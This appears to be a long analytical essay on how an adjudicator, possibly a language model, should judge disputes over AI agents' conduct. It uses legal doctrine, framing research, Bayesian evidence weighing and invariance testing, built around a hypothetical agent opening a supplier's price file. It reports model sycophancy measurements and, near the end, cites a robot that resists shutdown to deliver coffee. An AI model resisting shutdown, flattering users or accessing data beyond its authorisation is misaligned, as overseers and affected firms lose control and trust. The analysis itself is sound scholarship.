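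A military court took the harsher view in *United States v. Calley*. William Calley, an American officer, had deliberately shot Vietnamese villagers and claimed he was following orders. The court held that this was murder even if he believed the orders were lawful, because a man of ordinary sense would have known they were not. Kelman thinks Calley and the mistaken self-defender are alike, since each unreasonably believed he was allowed to kill. On his reading, the results differ only because the Code considered the belief and the shooting together, while the court considered them separately.

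The two cases differ in a more important way than Kelman allows. The self-defender is wrong about whether the stranger is attacking, which is a question of fact. Calley's mistake about whether anyone could lawfully order him to shoot villagers looks more like a mistake of law, which generally doesn't excuse. Kelman denies that Calley misunderstood his legal duties, but a court could reasonably disagree. It could then distinguish the cases without deciding how many events each one contains.

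### How general the description is

At 14:10 the retailer's agent looked up some numbers. It also read a supplier's confidential data, and it helped to keep dangerous heaters away from customers. All three descriptions are true of the same few seconds, and they differ in how much of the situation they include.

Kelman discusses a man who takes food to feed his starving family. Courts usually treat stealing as his intention and feeding the family as only his motive. But the man may never have thought of it as stealing. He intended, in a narrow sense, to put a loaf in his bag and, in a broad sense, to feed his children. The court chooses a description between these two that makes his intention criminal.

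The same choice arises when someone attempts a crime that can't succeed. Suppose a man agrees to buy a stolen television, but the police have already recovered it and are using it as bait, so it is no longer legally stolen. He tried to receive stolen goods if we describe his intent broadly, but only this particular television if we describe it narrowly. Kelman argues that courts and commentators switch between the two kinds of description in such cases without explaining why.

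### Intentional under one description

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) helps explain why these descriptions can lead to different rulings. In her example, a man sawing a plank is also sawing oak, sawing one of Smith's planks and making a lot of sawdust. Anscombe treats these as descriptions of a single action, which he may know he is doing under one description but not under another. If someone asks why he is sawing Smith's plank, and he sincerely replies that he didn't know it was Smith's, then he was sawing the plank intentionally but was not intentionally sawing Smith's plank, even though it was Smith's.

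Donald Davidson gave a similar example in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). A man comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light, illuminates the room and alerts a prowler he doesn't know about. Davidson counted this as one action with four descriptions. The man's reason, wanting light, explains why he flipped the switch but not why he alerted the prowler. The action has the same effects under every description but is intentional under only some of them.

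(Other philosophers, notably Alvin Goldman, count flipping the switch and alerting the prowler as different acts. This changes little for a ruling, since the adjudicator must then work out which of the acts the rule concerns.)

Knowing exactly what an agent did therefore isn't enough to apply a rule that requires intent. Suppose the retailer kept its own price list at almost the same address as the supplier's, and the agent mistook the supplier's file for the retailer's. The server would have recorded the same request whether or not the agent knew whose file it was. But if an agent can have beliefs and intentions at all, this one intentionally opened a file without intentionally using another party's data.

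Anscombe's approach also answers part of Kelman's objection about the starving family. If the man knows that the loaf belongs to the baker, he intentionally takes someone else's property, and he does it to feed his children. Both descriptions are true, so the court need not choose between them. The relevant description for the theft charge is that he took another person's property, whether or not he had the word "theft" in mind, and for a plea of necessity it is that he was preventing starvation. Kelman can still object to the legislature's decision about which descriptions count, but that is an objection to the rule, not to how the court described the act.

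### What is left out

A retailer might write, "The agent asked the supplier for access at 14:05 and opened the file at 14:10." Most readers would conclude that the supplier had agreed, but the sentence would still be true if the supplier had refused at 14:07.

Katz (1994), in *Proximate Cause in Michael Moore's Act and Crime*, recounts that when Abraham Lincoln ran for Congress, his opponent suggested that he was not truly religious. Lincoln published a statement that he had never denied the truth of the Scriptures and had never spoken with intentional disrespect of religion in general. Most readers took this as a denial of the charge, although he did not write that he believed the Scriptures or that he was a Christian. His law partner later left little doubt that the charge was essentially correct.

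Katz thinks Lincoln would have done wrong by lying but did nothing wrong by misleading people in this way. Some laws are stricter. For example, the American securities regulation Rule 10b-5 prohibits leaving out a material fact needed to keep a statement from being misleading.

An adjudicator doesn't have to decide whether the retailer was dishonest. The refusal is a material fact, so it should affect the ruling once someone adds it to the account. However, a reader can't tell from the retailer's sentence that anything is missing. Full disclosure solves this problem, but it doesn't settle the dispute about the deleted list, where both parties have already disclosed everything.

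### Whether the rule settles the choice

The legal philosopher Michael Moore denied that courts choose a time frame. In a passage Katz quotes from *Act and Crime* (1993), Moore argues that a court may search the whole history of the universe for a moment at which the defendant acted voluntarily and with the required state of mind. If that act was also the *proximate* cause of the forbidden result, a cause close enough for the law to hold him responsible, he is liable unless he has a defence. Decina meets this test because he drove while knowing the risk, and his driving caused the deaths. Martin does not meet it because, although he drank voluntarily, the officers' deliberate decision to take him outside came between the drinking and his appearance in public.

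This is a good account of *Decina*. In *Martin* it moves the disagreement from time to causation, since Kelman could still ask why a predictable arrest should break the causal chain. But Moore can at least state a principle that a court can apply to the next case, which is that another person's deliberate act usually breaks the chain.

Katz doubts that Moore's test is complete. In an example he takes from the philosophers Christopher Boorse and Roy Sorensen, Angela is the last person in a queue for cinema tickets when she sees a man about to shoot her. She knows that the bullet can kill only one person. She leaps aside, and it kills Brenda, who is next in the queue. Angela acted voluntarily, and Katz considers her leap a proximate cause of the death, but he doesn't think she is guilty of anything, as she would be if she had pulled Brenda in front of her as a shield. Something besides the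 act, the state of mind and the causal link must therefore matter. A court could search the whole timeline and still have to decide what that something is.

Husak and McLaughlin reply to Larry Alexander's version of Kelman's argument. Alexander discussed three drivers charged with strict-liability traffic offences. One ran a red light after his brakes failed, and another was speeding because his accelerator broke. Both were acquitted. The third, Baker, was speeding because his cruise control had stuck, and a Kansas court upheld his conviction. Alexander thought the court had arbitrarily started Baker's story earlier, when he switched on the cruise control. Under strict liability, no culpable choice marks where the story should begin.

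Husak and McLaughlin answer that the Kansas court instead reasoned that brakes and accelerators are essential to driving, whereas a driver who uses cruise control has voluntarily delegated part of his task to a device and remains responsible for the result. The same argument could be made against a company whose purchasing agent misbehaves. Husak and McLaughlin find the court's reasoning unconvincing and suspect that it should have acquitted Baker. But a badly reasoned decision differs from an arbitrary one because others can examine the reasons and show what is wrong with them.

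The wording of the rule often settles the choice. For example, the Model Penal Code limits the choice-of-evils defense when the defendant recklessly created the emergency, so a court applying that limit would have to consider the deletion at 9:00, whichever party told the story.

A rule's purpose can also settle the question. A $1,000 limit is presumably meant to have a human check large commitments, so the ten instalments should count as one payment. American law requires banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 and expressly makes it a crime to split a deposit to avoid the report. Where a rule's wording and purpose are both unclear, an earlier ruling on a similar case may settle it.

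Kelman concedes part of this in a later book that Husak and McLaughlin quote. He accepts that settled legal *practice* is possible and says he could have predicted how courts would decide, but he denies that anyone can give a consistent justification for the practice.

This concession matters a great deal for an adjudicator of agents' conduct. A buyer in Hadfield and Weingast's model mainly needs to know what the ruling will be. If a published rule added up all payments to one recipient within 24 hours, the 24-hour window would be somewhat arbitrary, but every agent could comply with the rule. Kelman's criticism is more worrying when neither the rule nor any precedent sets a time frame and the adjudicator adopts the one in whichever account it happens to read.

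### What a speaker's choice of words can reveal

Someone whose judgment changes when an act is described differently may not be making a mistake. The usual view of the disease problem is that people chose irrationally, because the descriptions in terms of lives saved and lives lost were equivalent. Description invariance, the principle that rational preferences should not depend on how the same outcome is described, seems hard to reject.

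Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, argue that this criticism depends on an incomplete idea of equivalence. Even when two statements are logically equivalent, meaning that neither can be true without the other, a listener can learn something from which one the speaker chooses. They call two frames *information equivalent* only if the listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker used. A person who responds differently to frames that are not information equivalent is not necessarily irrational.

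In a standard example, people rate minced beef more highly when it is labelled "75% lean" than when it is labelled "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe two explanations. The traditional one is that "lean" has more pleasant associations, so the preference is a bias. The other is that people tend to mention leanness when the beef is leaner than usual and fat when it is fattier than usual. The listener therefore learns from the wording how this beef compares with other beef, and it is sensible to take that into account.

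Bayes' rule shows how much the listener should learn. Let H be the hypothesis that the beef is leaner than usual, and f the speaker's use of the word "lean". Then

P(H | f) / P(not H | f) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(f | H) / P(f | not H)]

Suppose a butcher with nothing to sell uses the word "lean" 80 percent of the time when the beef is leaner than usual and 40 percent of the time when it isn't. A listener who began with even odds should move to odds of two to one, or a probability of about 67 percent. An advertiser uses "lean" every time, whether or not the beef is leaner than usual, so hearing the word from an advertiser should not change the listener's odds.

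The same calculation applies to an adjudicator that reads "raided" instead of "opened". If a passer-by with no stake in the case chose "raided", the word would be some evidence that he had seen something bad, and the adjudicator should find out what. Swapping the verb in his account might therefore change more than the wording. A supplier seeking a ruling against the retailer would probably write "raided" whatever had happened, so the verb carries almost no information and swapping it is a wording-only change.

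A party's words can still be informative when they go against its interest. If the retailer wrote that its agent had "raided" the server, P(f | not H) would be very small, and the adjudicator should give the word weight. Silence can be informative for the same reason. If a supplier controls the access log and doesn't produce it, the adjudicator has some reason to suspect that the log would help the retailer.

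None of this shows that people or language models make these inferences when a frame changes their judgment. Leong and colleagues (2017) describe a rival account, query theory, in which the word "lean" leads people to retrieve favourable evidence first, and therefore more of it. The order of retrieval has nothing to do with the quality of the beef, so the resulting judgment would be biased even if a careful listener could have reached it by inference. Some of the changes that van Nuenen and Sachdeva found after altering a story's point of view could also reflect reasonable inferences about the narrator, but their experiment doesn't separate these from bias.

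### Reasons that only one frame brings out

In *Frame It Again* (2020) and the article "Rational Framing Effects" (2022), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez makes the bolder claim that a person can know that two descriptions refer to the same action and still reasonably value it differently under each.

One of Bermúdez's examples is Agamemnon, the Greek commander whose fleet cannot sail for Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon would rather follow Artemis's will than fail his ships and people, but he would also rather fail them than murder his daughter. He knows that following Artemis's will means murdering his daughter, so his preferences are incoherent on the standard view. Bermúdez thinks that each description brings out genuine reasons, and that someone who saw the choice in only one way would understand it less well.

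This goes beyond what Sher and McKenzie claim. They can accept description invariance and argue that many experiments don't test it, because the frames convey different information. Agamemnon learns nothing from switching descriptions, so if his preferences are rational, description invariance is wrong.

An obvious reply is that Agamemnon should put all the reasons into one description. He can obey a goddess, save the expedition and kill his child, or he can go home, and he must decide which he prefers. He may find this agonising, but he no longer has to rank the same action in two places. A defender of Bermúdez can answer that people often discover such reasons only by looking at a choice in several ways. That is plausible, but it shows only that frames help people find reasons, not that the final decision should depend on which frame came last.

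The commentators criticised Bermúdez for different reasons. Mandel (2022), in *Framing, equivalence, and rational inference*, finds his case unconvincing and objects that he says too little about whether the frames in the experiments are equivalent. If a reader takes "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", for instance, the two versions of the disease problem describe different prospects, and choosing differently in each doesn't violate invariance. Flusberg, Thibodeau and Holmes (2022) agree that framing effects are less irrational than most people suppose, but they think Bermúdez neglects communication. In their view, ordinary reasoning about what a speaker means explains many of these effects. Żuradzki (2022), in *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, thinks more framing effects may be rational than Bermúdez allows, including those in many of the classic experiments.

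The source of a frame also matters, because someone can reason well within a frame that he had no good reason to adopt. This is a serious worry when an opponent in a dispute has supplied the frame, but a minor one when a person is trying out several frames in private.

### Taking the frame from the rule

Agamemnon has to work out what he cares about most, whereas an adjudicator applies a rule that already determines which reasons count. A description that brings out some other reason, however good, should therefore not change the ruling.

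Frames are more useful under an open-ended exception such as "necessary to prevent greater harm". The retailer's account draws attention to the risk of fire. The supplier's points to the damage a firm may suffer when others can read its prices, which an adjudicator thinking only about fires might overlook. The adjudicator therefore has good reason to read both accounts, but it should collect the relevant harms from them and compare those harms once. If it makes a separate comparison within each account, it may reach a different verdict each time.

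The adjudicator should take the time frame, unit of action and level of description from the rule wherever the rule provides them. Under the $1,000 limit, it should decide what counts as one payment before looking at how the company or the vendor describes the ten instalments. Otherwise, it may adopt a definition that suits the more persuasive account. If the rule defines a payment and both parties accept the same bank statement, but the adjudicator would rule differently after reading "ten small payments" than after reading "one large payment", the difference is a spurious change.

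When the rule and the precedents leave the choice open, two careful adjudicators may disagree about the price file without either having misread the record. Testing such a case with more re-descriptions could show that a model's ruling is unstable, but not which ruling is correct. The adjudicator can at least state in its ruling that it considered events from 9:00 onwards, explain why, and use the same approach in the next case. Whoever maintains the rule can then accept that approach or change it. Here it would be enough to add one sentence saying that an agent cannot rely on a necessity it recklessly created. The parties would still argue about whether deleting the list was reckless, but the retailer could no longer avoid the question by starting its account at 14:02.

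## A test for whether a changed ruling is correct

Suppose the adjudicator rules "forbidden" on the supplier's bare account of the price-file case and "permitted" on a later account. The retailer will claim that the adjudicator has now seen the facts, and the supplier will claim that it fell for a better story. Another firm that wants to know who is right can work through seven steps:

1. List every difference between the two descriptions.
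2. Label each difference as wording, source, selection or fact.
3. Decide whether the rule, as it stood before the dispute, makes the difference material.
4. Predict from the rule which way the ruling should move, if at all.
5. Decide whether the evidence establishes the new fact.
6. Swap the parties, and check that the same fact would count if the other side offered it.
7. Check that the adjudicator's stated reasons cite the fact.

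The tester should finish the first five steps before she looks at the second ruling. Almost every re-description contains some new detail, so if she already knows that the ruling changed, she can usually find a detail that seems to explain the change. She should also submit each description several times to measure how much the rulings vary when the description stays the same.

### Sorting the differences

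The list has to include what the second account omits as well as what it adds. One of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's rewrites added a line of self-defence but also deleted a sign of remorse, and a tester who listed only additions would have missed the deletion.

Two accounts can differ in wording, source, selection or fact. Replacing "opened" with "raided" changes the wording. The source differs when someone else tells the story or vouches for a document. The selection differs when both accounts fit the same record but include different parts of it, and the facts differ when one account makes a claim about the world that the other doesn't. One edit may need two labels. When the retailer tells the story, for instance, the source changes and the retailer also concedes a fact.

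Selection needs a separate label because its remedy is to restore the missing part. US federal courts do this under Rule 106 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If a party introduces part of a statement, its opponent may require the introduction of any other part that in fairness should be considered with it. So if the retailer mentions its agent's request for access but leaves out the supplier's refusal, the supplier can add the refusal, which then goes on the list as a fact.

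### What the rule makes relevant

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact more or less probable and that fact is "of consequence in determining the action". The procedure checks these two conditions separately because an adjudicator may accept weak proof of an important fact or rely on a well-proven fact that has no bearing on the ruling.

A fact "of consequence" is close to a material fact in this terminology. According to the notes in Justia's *Rule 401. Test for Relevant Evidence*, the rule's drafters avoided the word "material" because they considered it ambiguous and loosely used. They also explained that relevance is a relation between an item of evidence and something a party may properly prove, not an inherent property of the item.

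The same fact can be relevant for one purpose and not for another. Suppose the supplier adds that the retailer's agent opened a different firm's file in January and that the firm complained. Rule 404 would not let a party use this to show that the agent tends to pry and therefore pried again. A party might still use it to prove knowledge, if the rule in question punished only knowing access. Rule 105 would then require the court, on request, to limit the evidence to that purpose. A tester should therefore record which part of the rule each fact bears on, because labeling a fact only as "material" leaves room for the inference that Rule 404 forbids.

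She should also use the rule as it stood before the dispute. The legal scholar A. L. Goodhart wrote in 1930, "It is by his choice of the material facts that the judge creates law." If he was right, an adjudicator that decides what is material after hearing a party's moving story has written a new rule for that party. Lawyers still dispute the claim, and *Determining the Ratio Decidendi of a Case* (2018) argues that it is false. The precaution is sensible either way, because an adjudicator that fixes the material questions in advance can't choose them to suit a party.

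Nobody can list in advance every fact that would be material under an exception such as "necessary to prevent greater harm". But the tester can set the questions that material facts must help answer: what harm was threatened, what else the agent could have done, and what harm the access caused. A recall notice can help answer one of these questions even if nobody thought of recalls when writing the rule.

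### Relevant evidence that also inflames

Suppose the retailer proves the danger from the heaters with a photograph of a burnt nursery. The photograph is relevant, but it may also sway the adjudicator in a way unrelated to the size of the risk.

Rule 403 lets a court exclude relevant evidence if certain dangers, such as unfair prejudice, substantially outweigh its value as proof. The drafters' notes, in Justia's *Rule 403*, define unfair prejudice as "an undue tendency to suggest decision on an improper basis", often an emotional one. Evidence isn't unfairly prejudicial merely because it damages a party's case. If it were, *§ 9.05 Rule 403 "Balancing"* notes, courts would have to exclude confessions. So the supplier can't object to the access log merely because the log would make the supplier lose.

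The leading decision on how to strike the balance is the Supreme Court's *Old Chief v. United States* (1997), which FindLaw reproduces. After a fight involving at least one gunshot, prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with assault and with possessing a gun as a convicted felon. His earlier conviction was for an assault that caused serious injury. He feared that jurors who heard this would convict him because they thought he was violent, so he offered to admit that he had a conviction of the kind the gun law required. The prosecution refused the offer and showed the jury the full record.

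The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the trial judge should have accepted the admission. The name of the earlier crime was relevant, but it proved nothing about the defendant's legal status that the admission didn't also prove. Justice Souter wrote for the majority that a judge should compare an item of evidence with the available substitutes rather than judge it alone. Otherwise, a party could always offer the most inflammatory of several equally good proofs and, at worst, have to fall back on a milder one.

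A tester can run this comparison as an experiment by replacing the photograph with a sentence stating that a heater of this model set fire to a child's room, then submitting the case again. If the adjudicator permits the access only when the case includes the photograph, something other than the stated fact is affecting the ruling.

The substitute must be equivalent, though, and Souter gave reasons to doubt that it often is. He limited the ruling largely to proof of a person's legal status. In general, he wrote, prosecutors may prove their case with evidence of their own choosing, because "a syllogism is not a story". One piece of concrete evidence may bear on several elements of a crime. The photograph might show that the fire spread within minutes, which affects how urgent the recall was, and a bare sentence would omit that. His other reasons concern human jurors, who may hesitate to convict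 on abstractions or may hold a gap in the story against the prosecution. Those reasons carry less weight when the judge is a language model with a written rule.

### Predicting the direction

When nobody knows the right output for any single input, software testers can run a program on two related inputs and check the relation between the outputs. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) traces CheckList, a well-known method for testing language software, to this idea. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020) for models much simpler than today's adjudicators.

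Two of its test types match the two kinds of pair an adjudicator needs. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that an *invariance test* makes a change that should not affect the output. A *directional expectation test* makes a change that should move the output in a particular way. Replacing "opened" with "raided" is an invariance test, and adding the access log is a directional test.

The rule determines which way a new fact should change a ruling. Valid access removes a condition for "forbidden", so the log can only help the retailer. An adjudicator that switched from "permitted" to "forbidden" after receiving the log would be responding to a material fact but still making an error. A flip rate alone can't identify this error because it counts flips in both directions.

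Some facts don't clearly support a harsher or a more lenient ruling. For example, a task record showing that the agent copied the whole price file fits a hurried search for lot numbers, but it also suggests that the agent took more than it needed. The tester should then record that she has no prediction. Otherwise she will be tempted to supply one after seeing the ruling.

Writing expectations down seems to help. In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who used CheckList created twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it.

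### Weighing the new evidence

The log supports the claim that the supplier gave access, but a log can be wrong. Bayes' rule shows how far it should move the adjudicator. Suppose that in earlier disputes of this type, four accesses in five turned out to be unauthorised. The starting odds are then 4 to 1, or 80 percent, that this one was too. Suppose also that such a log entry is ten times likelier to exist if the supplier had authorised the access than if it hadn't. Then

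new odds of unauthorised access = 4 × 1/10 = 0.4

and the probability is 0.4 / 1.4, or about 29 percent.

In another case, the retailer's statement that its agent had permission replaces the log. If firms would make this statement equally often whether or not it was true, the ratio is 1, so the odds remain 4 to 1 and the probability stays at 80 percent.

The figure of ten is a guess, but the adjudicator doesn't need a precise one. If it rules for whichever possibility is more likely, the log should change the ruling whenever the log is more than four times as likely under authorised access as under unauthorised access. If it were only three times as likely, the probability of unauthorised access would fall to 57 percent and the ruling should stay the same. The log would still be relevant under Rule 401, whose drafters quoted the maxim "A brick is not a wall" to explain that an item of evidence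 need not prove a case by itself. So an adjudicator that keeps its ruling after receiving relevant evidence hasn't necessarily overlooked that evidence. To check, the tester can ask for the probability of unauthorised access along with each ruling and see whether it fell.

The ruling can also depend on the standard of proof. If the retailer must show that authorisation was at least 75 percent probable, the ruling remains "forbidden", because the probability given the log is only 71 percent. The rule does not state a standard, so two adjudicators could agree about every piece of evidence and still rule differently.

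A copy of evidence already submitted adds little. Once the retailer has submitted the log, a screenshot of it or a summary of that screenshot is about equally likely whether or not the access was authorised, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. An adjudicator that multiplied the odds by ten for the log and again for each copy would soon be almost certain on the basis of a single log. An email in which the supplier separately confirmed the access would deserve more weight than a copy.

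A fact may also be relevant only if another fact is true. Rule 104(b) then requires enough evidence of that other fact to support a finding that it is true. In the drafters' example, a spoken warning proves that someone had notice only if that person heard it. In the price-file case, the recall notice shows that there was an emergency, but only the task record connects the emergency to the opening of the file.

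Language models may not do this arithmetic reliably. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models for the probability of an outcome, then for the probability of some evidence if the outcome occurred and if it didn't. From these answers they calculated the probability each model should give the outcome after seeing the evidence, and compared it with the probability the model actually gave. With no outside opinion in the prompt, the typical gap (the root mean square error) was about 0.20 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. An error of 0.20 would turn 71 percent into 51 or 91. Most of the models tested were small, and newer ones may do better, but an adjudicator could instead estimate the ratios and leave the multiplication to ordinary code, although framing could still bias the estimates.

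### Swapping the parties

The simplest swap reverses the parties' roles in the dispute. The supplier's agent now opens a file on the retailer's server, and the retailer's log shows that the retailer had granted access. Every fact that matters under the rule is the same except for which party is which, so the accused agent should get the same ruling.

The tester could instead keep the dispute and change only who submits the log. The result is harder to interpret, because who submits a document can be a legitimate reason to trust it. For example, an entry from the supplier's server is more convincing when the supplier produces it against its own interest than when the retailer produces a copy. The tester can largely avoid this problem by having a neutral host certify the log in both versions.

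Atwell and colleagues faced a similar difficulty in measuring sycophancy. If a user says "I believe this action is immoral", the opinion could count as evidence, so a model that moves towards it isn't necessarily flattering the user. They therefore tested each case with no opinion, with an opinion from a named third party, and with the same opinion from the user. The last two versions differ only in the source of the opinion. They measured shifts in log odds. Starting from 50 percent, a shift of 0.4 leads to about 60 percent and a shift of 1.16 to about 76 percent.

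| Model | Shift for a third party's opinion | Further shift when the opinion is the user's |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.323 | 0.075 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | −0.042 | 1.163 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained with BayesSFT | 0.657 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained with BayesDPO | 0.294 | 0.408 |

(The third-party figures for Claude Haiku 4.5, untrained Llama and BayesDPO were not statistically significant.)

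Every model moved further for the user than for the third party, but GPT-4o-mini did so only slightly, so by this measure it is not very sycophantic. For an adjudicator, the shift of 0.323 may be the bigger concern, because a party's unsupported opinion about its own case should have almost no effect on the ruling, whoever that party is.

The same problem appears in Llama after BayesSFT, which trains a model on those of its own answers that best fit Bayes' rule. The extra pull of the user's opinion fell from 1.163 to 0.120, but the pull of a third party's opinion rose from roughly zero to 0.657. The model treated the two sources more equally partly because anyone could sway it more easily. A swap can expose favouritism, but an adjudicator that passes it may be too easily swayed by both sides alike.

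Atwell and colleagues also found that sycophancy can make a model more accurate by accident. When GPT-4o-mini had reacted too strongly to the evidence, adding the user's agreeing opinion raised its error by 0.097. When it had reacted too weakly, the opinion lowered its error by 0.104, because it pushed the model further in the right direction. Similarly, an adjudicator that undervalues logs but favours whoever is asking would rule correctly when the retailer submitted a valid log, but would probably fail when the supplier brought the case and attached the same log. The swap can reveal this weakness, which a single correct change of ruling can't. *SWAY* (2026) also uses counterfactuals to measure sycophancy.

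### Checking the reasons

If the adjudicator rules "permitted" after receiving the log but explains that the retailer "acted in good faith", it has reached the right ruling for a reason that isn't in the rule. It would probably also rule "permitted" for a sincere firm that had no access.

The opposite case, in which the adjudicator may cite the log although something else caused the ruling, is harder. Blandfort and colleagues' results suggest that a citation is weak evidence of what caused a ruling. The tester can check it by removing only the log. If the ruling stays "permitted", either another fact was sufficient or the cited reason wasn't the real one. She can also replace the log with an equally official-looking entry for a different file, which should not help the retailer.

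Reasons also matter to firms that weren't part of the case. Goodhart held that a precedent's principle depends on the facts the judge treated as material. When a court gives no opinion, he would count every fact in the record as material unless it is plainly immaterial, which makes the principle much narrower. If an adjudicator published only the word "permitted", other firms could safely rely on the ruling only in nearly identical cases. If it added "because the supplier's administrator had granted read access and nobody had withdrawn it", they would know that the date and the product didn't matter.

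### The six versions of the price-file case

Under the original rule, either authorisation or the need to prevent greater harm clears the agent. As before, we assume that the agent's side must show one of these, but only has to show that its claim is more likely than not.

| Version | Difference from the bare account | Label | Correct ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bare act | None | None | Forbidden |
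| 2. Loaded verbs | "Raided" or "consulted" for "opened" | Wording | Forbidden |
| 3. The other side's telling | The retailer submits the case and calls the agent its own | Source, and a conceded fact | Forbidden |
| 4. Access log | The supplier had granted read access | Fact | Permitted |
| 5. Safety recall | The agent needed lot numbers to stop the sale of dangerous heaters | Fact | Permitted |
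| 6. Bare claim of good purpose | The retailer says the agent acted to protect customers | Claimed fact | Forbidden |

The bare act is forbidden only because of the assumption about who has the burden of proof. If the rule didn't assign that burden, and the adjudicator didn't know how earlier disputes turned out, the correct ruling would be undetermined for the bare act, and also for the versions with the loaded verbs, the retailer's telling and the bare claim. A tester could still say that the adjudicator should treat the first three versions alike.

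The retailer's account adds one new fact, its admission that the agent was its own. This makes it more certain that the conduct occurred but doesn't change whether the conduct was authorised, so it gives the adjudicator no reason to rule "permitted".

The access log passes each step of the test, based on an estimate that the log is ten times more likely if the supplier had authorised the access than if it had not. The log would fail the test if the administrator had no right to grant access.

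The safety recall leaves the probability that the access was unauthorised at 80 percent, but the ruling changes because the exception makes authorisation unnecessary. The notice establishes the danger, the task record connects it to the agent's search, and the agent had no access to another list. The adjudicator must also find that the risk of fire outweighs the harm of letting a customer see a supplier's prices, which seems easy on these facts. The ruling should cover only opening the file to check lot numbers. If the retailer later used the prices to bargain with the supplier, the recall wouldn't justify that separate act.

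This ruling becomes undetermined if the record also shows, as in the parties' joint version, that the agent had deleted the retailer's own list that morning.

The agent's claim of good purpose fails the test because no evidence establishes it. An agent that was after the prices could have made the same claim.

### When the rule has no answer

The procedure relies on agreement about what is material, but careful readers can disagree about that in good faith. In *Old Chief*, the majority thought all that mattered under the gun law was whether the defendant belonged to a class of convicts. Justice O'Connor, in dissent, pointed out that Congress had excluded certain business crimes and minor state offences from that class, and inferred that Congress expected jurors to learn which crime the defendant had committed. Nine judges with the same statute and record split five to four over whether the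 name of the crime mattered. A tester applying the seven steps to that case would have had to choose a side before predicting anything.

A new fact can also expose a gap in the rule that nobody had noticed. Suppose the supplier granted access on March 1 to "the retailer's purchasing agent", and on March 2 the retailer replaced the language model on which the agent ran. The agent has the same account and tasks, but its behaviour may be quite different. The rule doesn't settle whether the supplier authorised the agent that opened the file on March 3, because whoever wrote it assumed that an agent stays the same agent. The tester can't predict which way the new fact should move the ruling, and shouldn't count either ruling as an error.

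One remedy is to let the first ruling decide later cases. If the adjudicator holds that an account keeps its access when its model changes, other firms can plan around that. But it will be unclear whether the ruling covers only this upgrade, any model from the same developer, or even a cheap model known to leak data. Legal scholars disagree about whether a precedent's facts are the particular facts of its case, which later judges apply by analogy, or classes of facts, which they apply as a rule.

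The judge's own statement of the rule may not supply the principle of the case. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law* discusses four ways this can happen: the opinion may contain no rule, the rule may be too wide or too narrow, or several appeal judges may each state a different one. An operator who takes a majority vote among several models should expect the last problem. Three models might all rule "permitted", one because access follows the account, another because the supplier never objected, and the third because the new model was safer. The retailer would win, but the next firm would have no agreed rule to follow.

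Published reasons at least let outsiders see this. The supplier can argue that the adjudicator extended a grant of access beyond what the supplier had agreed to. If enough suppliers share that view, whoever maintains the rule can change it.

A recent proposal to amend the federal evidence rules suggests how such a change might work. Rule 609 covers attacking a witness's credibility with past convictions, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules had to decide when the rule's ten-year period should end. According to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026), the committee chose the start of the trial because it considered that date the easiest to administer and the hardest to manipulate. A rule about replaced models could use the same criteria and end access when a server records the change of model, so that neither party could dispute the date afterwards.

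However, amending a rule is slow. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records that the committee approved the Rule 609 draft for public comment in spring 2025 and was still discussing it in May 2026. Agents could repeat the disputed conduct many thousands of times in a year. Fifteen comments is also a small number, and the named commenters include associations of judges, trial lawyers and defence lawyers. If large retailers are the only firms with staff to comment on an adjudicator's rules, the rules will probably come to suit them.

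An amendment also does little to help the firm whose case revealed the gap. In April, the Supreme Court of the United States (2026) ordered a change to Rule 801 that takes effect on December 1 and will apply to pending cases only as far as is just and practicable. A precedent has the opposite problem, since the adjudicator applies it to a retailer that couldn't have known about it. It may be fairest to announce the new reading but impose no sanction for earlier conduct. Many agents could then use the same gap without sanction before the first ruling appeared.

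Some disagreements would remain no matter how much was published. A supplier may sincerely think that a competitor's agent is never entitled to read the supplier's files, whatever the risk to a retailer's customers. Published comments and reasons can show that most firms reject this view, and the adjudicator can then apply the exception consistently. The supplier will still think the ruling is wrong, and it may prefer to deal only with firms that accept a stricter rule.

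## Establishing an AI agent's intent and circumstances

In the price-file case, the agent's task record shows it checking lot numbers against a recall notice. The supplier could accept that record and still argue that the agent wanted the wholesale prices, which were in the same file, and that the recall only gave it an opportunity. To rule on this argument, an adjudicator needs a definition of intent that applies to software and evidence of intent that doesn't depend on the retailer's word.

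### A definition based on what the agent would have done

Computer scientists have defined intent without referring to consciousness. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) starts from a counterfactual: roughly, someone intends an outcome if they would not have acted had the act made no difference to that outcome. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea to machine learning systems. Under its basic test, an agent intended an outcome if doing something else would have been at least as good for the agent, had that also produced the outcome.

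In one example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay him anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would start the fire even if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but he would still be at fault under a rule that requires only knowledge. Necessary steps towards a goal also count as intended, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to deliver coffee intends to stay on.

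The basic test fails when an agent has two reasons and either would be enough. Suppose the retailer's agent gains 5 from having the lot numbers and 4 from knowing the prices, and opening the file costs it 1:

| What the agent would get anyway | Value of leaving the file closed | Value of opening it | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8 | Opens it |
| The lot numbers | 5 | 8 | Opens it |
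| The prices | 4 | 8 | Opens it |
| Both | 9 | 8 | Leaves it closed |

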